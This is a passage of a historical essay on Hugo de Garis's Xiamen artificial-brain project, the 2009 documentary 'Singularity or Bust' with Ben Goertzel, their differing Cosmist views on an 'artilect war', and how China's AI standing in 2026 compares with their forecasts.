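De Garis retired in late 2010, about a year before the project's planned end. No known report gives the largest number of modules the Xiamen laboratory connected. In October 2008 the team was about to design a "micro-brain" of a dozen or so modules and planned to build brains of 10, 20, 50 and 100 modules in the second year. In *Will China Build AGI First?* (2009), Goertzel mentions showing the laboratory's robot to Chinese officials that year, but he does not say how many modules were running it. In the 2011 chapter, de Garis and colleagues still write that the brain "will eventually contain" thousands of pattern recognisers.

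Lizzy, with at most about a dozen modules, is the largest connected system that de Garis describes as running in any of these papers. He publicised his targets for fifteen years, and he would almost certainly have reported a working brain of several thousand modules, which would have been the best result of his career. Still, the missing number does not prove that the team connected nothing, and his colleagues may have continued after he left.

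### A Chinese artificial brain administration

De Garis expected the project to lead to a much larger Chinese effort. In the October 2008 report, he predicts that artificial brains will be the world's largest industry by about 2030, because families will pay well for robots that can clean, babysit and walk the dog. He wanted China to dominate this industry. He and his supporters planned to lobby two government ministers for a twenty-year strategy, including a Chinese Artificial Brain Administration modelled on NASA. The agency would exist within five to ten years and employ thousands of scientists and engineers, and he expected other countries to copy it.

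He had made similar forecasts before. In 1997 he wanted Japan to put 2,000 engineers to work on a brain of 10 million modules between 2000 and 2005. In 2001 he and Korkin thought national brain-building organisations were likely within five to ten years if their first brain succeeded. Wood's post reminded one reader of the 1980s, when a book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck convinced him that Japan would be first to build thinking computers.

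China never created the agency. It did begin a nationwide effort in 2016 to "merge" artificial and human intelligence, according to *China AI Brain Research*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The date falls within de Garis's five to ten years, so he deserves some credit for expecting the Chinese state to take an interest in the field. But the 2016 effort did not continue his laboratory's work, and the national neuroscience programme known as the China Brain Project is also separate from his, despite the similar name.

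De Garis's choice of method has fared worse than his forecast of national interest. The leading AI companies in 2026 mostly train their networks by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error. With billions of weights, this is far more efficient than random variation.

The October 2008 report was partly an appeal for government support. It called for China to build the industry but didn't mention the artilect war or discuss the danger de Garis saw in the industry. In their 2001 article, de Garis and Korkin had told readers about gigadeath and called warning the public one of the major tasks of brain builders. De Garis was still open about his views in 2008, the year of his conference paper on the war.

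## What the footage in "Singularity or Bust" shows

Raj Dye, a former AI programmer, followed Goertzel and de Garis around Hong Kong and Xiamen in the summer of 2009. His 45-minute film shows the two men at work. According to 33rd Square's *Singularity or Bust* (2013), a notice on a technology news site, they were trying to get a NAO robot to hold a human conversation.

The film's dates are confusing because it took four years to appear online. The finished version is dated 2012. It won a best documentary award at the LA Cinema Festival of Hollywood in 2013, and by 1 November that year it was free to watch online.

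The working title, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try", came from Goertzel's talks. The New Atlantis (2009), covering that year's Singularity Summit, reported that he had first given a talk with the ten-year title in 2006 and now said he had seven years left, which put the deadline in 2016. In 2013 Goertzel told readers of the 33rd Square notice that the necessary "dramatic concerted effort" had still not happened. His forecast was hard to refute because he could blame any delay on a lack of effort.

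### The summer school in Xiamen

The occasion for the Xiamen filming was a summer school on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of human intellectual tasks. De Garis's laboratory hosted the school from 22 June to 3 July 2009, and a four-day workshop on OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project, followed. Goertzel came to Xiamen from a conference in Hong Kong, where he had led a workshop on machine consciousness. This probably explains the film's Hong Kong scenes.

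Dye videotaped all the lectures, and Goertzel thanked him for it in the retrospective he posted alongside *Will China Build AGI First?* Dye also recorded arguments during and after the talks. He was therefore helping the school's organisers while filming them, which gave him good access but made him less of an outsider than Gumbs had been.

De Garis had only a small part in the teaching that summer, even in his own laboratory. The provisional timetable in Xiamen University's *First International Summer School in Artificial General Intelligence* gives him two sessions, on evolvable neural networks and on the NAO as a platform for AGI. It gives Goertzel nine, four of them shared with colleagues. Goertzel's retrospective likewise lists detailed lectures on OpenCog and on designs by two other visiting researchers, Pei Wang and Joscha Bach, but only a "briefer discussion" of de Garis's approach.

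Goertzel missed most of the OpenCog workshop because he was meeting university officials to discuss funding for AGI research and showing them the laboratory's robot.

### What one viewer wrote down

The fullest account of the film is *“Singularity or Bust” full documentary*, a set of notes that an unnamed viewer typed while watching and posted on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. The discussion thread links to a web page from November 2013, so the notes probably date from that month or later.

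According to the viewer, de Garis was trying to get some of the large sums that one Chinese province was spending on computer science and software, so that he could start a machine intelligence and robotics effort in China and perhaps the world. He saw China as the next great culture and America as stagnant and "fat". Later in the film, he predicts a great debate as machines approach human intelligence, followed by a violent conflict between Cosmists and Terrans. He considers this worst case the most likely outcome and is glad he will be dead before it happens. The passage that IEET reposted confirms that the war argument is in the film.

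The argument was not new, but the film puts the warning next to the fundraising, which de Garis's October 2008 report had not done. In its 45 minutes, he looks for money to build intelligent machines and says that such machines will probably lead to a global war. His relief at missing the war fits his age, since he would be 103 in 2050. The relief also makes his position less comfortable, because the people who would have to live with the consequences were closer in age to his students.

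Goertzel gets more attention than de Garis. Of the viewer's 25 or so notes, ten are about Goertzel and roughly six are about de Garis or his laboratory. This is a crude measure, because a note may cover ten seconds or five minutes, but Goertzel later called the film the first made about his work. The notes describe his belief that even a coin has a trace of consciousness, his hope of ending suffering and death, and how having children weakened his wish to be immortal. He also says that building a thinking machine shouldn't be harder than building Google's search engine. Danaylov (2013), in *Singularity or Bust*, quotes another passage, in which Goertzel recalls starting out with several big problems, including starships, time machines and making people live forever. In his late twenties he decided to spend 80 per cent of his time on thinking machines.

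The viewer thought that people new to the subject could find better introductions, that people who knew it would learn little, and that the human story was not strong enough to carry the film. This is one person's opinion, and the notes are certainly incomplete. The viewer never mentions the "bit of a real-life love story" advertised in the film's publicity. But the publicity isn't a reliable guide either. It lists the robot's height as three feet, but a NAO is slightly under two feet tall.

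### The robot on camera

The robot first appears about 20 minutes into the film. Someone tells it to go right, and it falls over. In later scenes it walks unsteadily, the researchers talk to it a little, and it performs a couple of dance moves and kicks a ball.

None of this requires an evolved neural network. In the laboratory's design, evolved modules would choose movements such as dances and kicks, but commercial software would carry out the movements. The viewer describes no scene in which the robot recognises a person or chooses an action based on what it has seen, which would have best demonstrated de Garis's method.

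The fall is weak evidence against his method for the same reason. If the robot understood the command and lost its balance while turning, the language software had worked and the walking software had failed. A slippery floor could also have caused the fall, and a person at a keyboard may have triggered the turn. To find out why the robot turned and fell, a viewer would need to see which programs were running or hear someone explain them.

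The attempt at conversation probably owed more to Goertzel than to de Garis. Goertzel taught the summer school's sessions on software for understanding and producing English, one of them with Lian Ruiting, a doctoral student at Xiamen, while de Garis's published tests involved pictures. The LessWrong viewer thought the robot looked like "a cleverbot with legs", referring to a chatbot that replies with phrases collected from earlier conversations. This was only a first impression, since the viewer conceded that the film doesn't explain how the robot works. The team's own measure of success was persuading a sceptic that the robot had a brain behind it, and the viewer's reaction suggests that the footage would not have done so.

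Dye's footage shows the machine in 2009, more than a year into the project, when it could still fall over after a simple instruction. The papers and interviews lack this kind of record, because researchers choose which results to publish and people giving interviews can describe a machine as they expect it to be in three years. The fall is a useful correction to plans for tens of thousands of modules, although a single fall does not give a failure rate.

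### What the editing leaves out

Goertzel (2016), in *The film “Machine of Human Dreams”*, writes that Dye's film captures a slice of his life and work "with artistry and accuracy", though he finds the style rather like a home movie at times. He is well placed to judge because he was there, but he also had an interest in the film's success, since it spread his ideas and he promoted it. His praise is good evidence that the film did not misrepresent him, but much weaker evidence that it was fair to de Garis or told viewers enough about the laboratory.

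Most of the same post is about another documentary on Goertzel, by Roy Cohen, and Goertzel is more critical of that one. He complains that Cohen interviewed people who lived near New York because reaching others cost too much. Cohen also filmed the two main contributors to OpenCog but left them out. According to Goertzel, the most interesting work tended to happen when Cohen was away, and the finished film makes Goertzel seem to fail at everything he tries.

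Dye and his editor, Alex MacKenzie, must have made similar choices when they reduced a summer to 45 minutes. A viewer cannot tell how many times the robot tried the kick, or whether it usually fell. The notes name only Goertzel and de Garis. If the Chinese students and engineers who did much of the work appear in the film, they did not make enough of an impression for the note-taker to record what they said.

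Two of Dye's choices count in his favour. He kept the fall, which someone making an advertisement for the project would probably have cut. He also closed with a text stating that de Garis's laboratory had been dismantled and that the Chinese government was reconsidering whether home robots could be profitable. De Garis had expected such robots to become a huge industry.

### Two Cosmists who disagree

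De Garis has said he and Goertzel share the Cosmist vision, and Goertzel wrote a book called *A Cosmist Manifesto*. They disagree about politics. De Garis thinks the arrival of artilects will be extremely violent, while Goertzel thinks it can be peaceful and good for people.

They also agree that nobody can guarantee safety. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) consider it unlikely that any method will guarantee that advanced AGI is friendly to humans. But they argue that developers can try to improve the odds instead of either holding the technology back or proceeding recklessly. De Garis and Goertzel therefore disagree about how the public would respond to better odds. De Garis's Terrans demand zero risk, so a reduction from, say, 20 per cent to 2 would not satisfy them. Goertzel assumes that enough people would accept some risk in return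 for large benefits, as they do with most technologies. De Garis gives little evidence that so many people would demand zero risk, but people may not treat the risk of extinction like the risk of a car crash.

Goertzel's main political remedy is open source, which means publishing the program code so that anyone can use or change it. He insisted on it for his work with de Garis's laboratory and reported that the university did not object. He believed that humanity as a whole should develop AGI, and he took seriously the danger that any government might control the first AGI for its own narrow purposes.

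Open code would ease the rivalry between China and the United States, one of the causes of war in de Garis's forecast, because neither country would have to fear the other's secret program. It would do little to reassure Terrans, who fear the machine regardless of who owns it. It might even alarm them more, because a government can close a laboratory but cannot recall a program that thousands of people have copied.

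Goertzel's timetable also conflicts with de Garis's forecast, which depends on slow progress. If a singularity came within ten years, as Goertzel hoped, the human camps would have little time to form. If Goertzel had been right about the speed, he could also have been right that there would be no artilect war, even if the machines turned out not to be friendly.

The two men continued the discussion in the online magazine *H+*. *Between Ape and Artilect* (Goertzel, 2013) collects the exchanges, including one on whether there will be cyborgs and another in which de Garis interviews Goertzel about a "Sputnik" of AGI, a demonstration impressive enough to set off a race for funding. Goertzel explains in the introduction that he emailed questions to his subjects, replied to their answers and edited the results into a continuous dialogue. This gave de Garis more time than a film interview would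 to put his views exactly as he wanted, though Goertzel again had more control over the result.

### Could China lead?

Goertzel went to Xiamen partly to check de Garis's stories about China's potential for AGI research. In July 2009 he concluded that Chinese leadership in the field was "a definite possibility" and that de Garis was probably right, if a moderate number of AGI researchers from China and the West took up the opportunities there.

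He listed several advantages. China's economy was growing during a world recession, its universities taught mathematics very well, and skilled labour was cheap. Chinese funders had never been through an "AI winter", one of the periods when Western funding dried up because of disappointment with AI, so they had no grudge against the field. The central government could also commit huge resources quickly once it had decided that a technology mattered.

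On the other hand, he thought Chinese university courses were too narrow for a subject that draws on neuroscience and psychology as well as computing. Few people had managed complex software projects. In some laboratories, junior researchers did not feel free to criticise their superiors, and restrictions on travel and the internet cut researchers off from colleagues abroad. Most Chinese internet users could not read the blog where he made these points.

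Goertzel thought foreign experts could help with all of this. He predicted that if China failed to take the lead, it would be because it had not recruited and kept enough foreigners. He expected low salaries, a lack of jobs for spouses and dislike of the political system to make recruitment difficult. He had a personal stake in the argument, since he was considering spending a semester a year in China. He moved to Hong Kong in 2011.

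By late 2026 China was a close second to the United States in AI. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, or seven on average. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

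The race looks closer when measured by test scores. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a Stanford University estimate that the best American and Chinese models are 2.7 per cent apart. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reports a gap of about 3 per cent in October and calls it the lowest on record. Since Stanford had already published a lower number in April, these percentages must come from different measures and do not form a single trend. They are also compatible with a delay of several months, because half a year of progress may add only a few points when the best models all score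 near the top of a test.

China does lead in robots and in research publications, with 41 per cent of the top papers, according to Caixin's summary of the Stanford report. De Garis was wrong if he meant that China would be ahead overall by now, but he recognised its potential early.

Goertzel's explanation has proved less accurate than his forecast. Chinese companies came within months of the frontier mostly with Chinese researchers, without the influx of foreign leaders that he considered essential. Their main constraint is computing power, which he did not list. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. American export controls on chips make the shortage worse. Goertzel's omission is understandable, because hardly anyone in 2009 expected AI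 to need so much hardware, and de Garis had recently advertised his own method as cheap.

Central direction may also have mattered less than Goertzel expected. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns in the lead. A government can encourage competition among many companies with money and policy, but Goertzel had in mind a single national decision.

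His hope for open source has come partly true. Chinese developers release many capable models as open weights, so anyone can download and run the finished network. In 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. But developers usually keep the training data private, so these releases are less open than the shared international project Goertzel wanted. Openness also hasn't removed national rivalry from AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) treats China's open models as a strategy that reinforces its industrial dominance.
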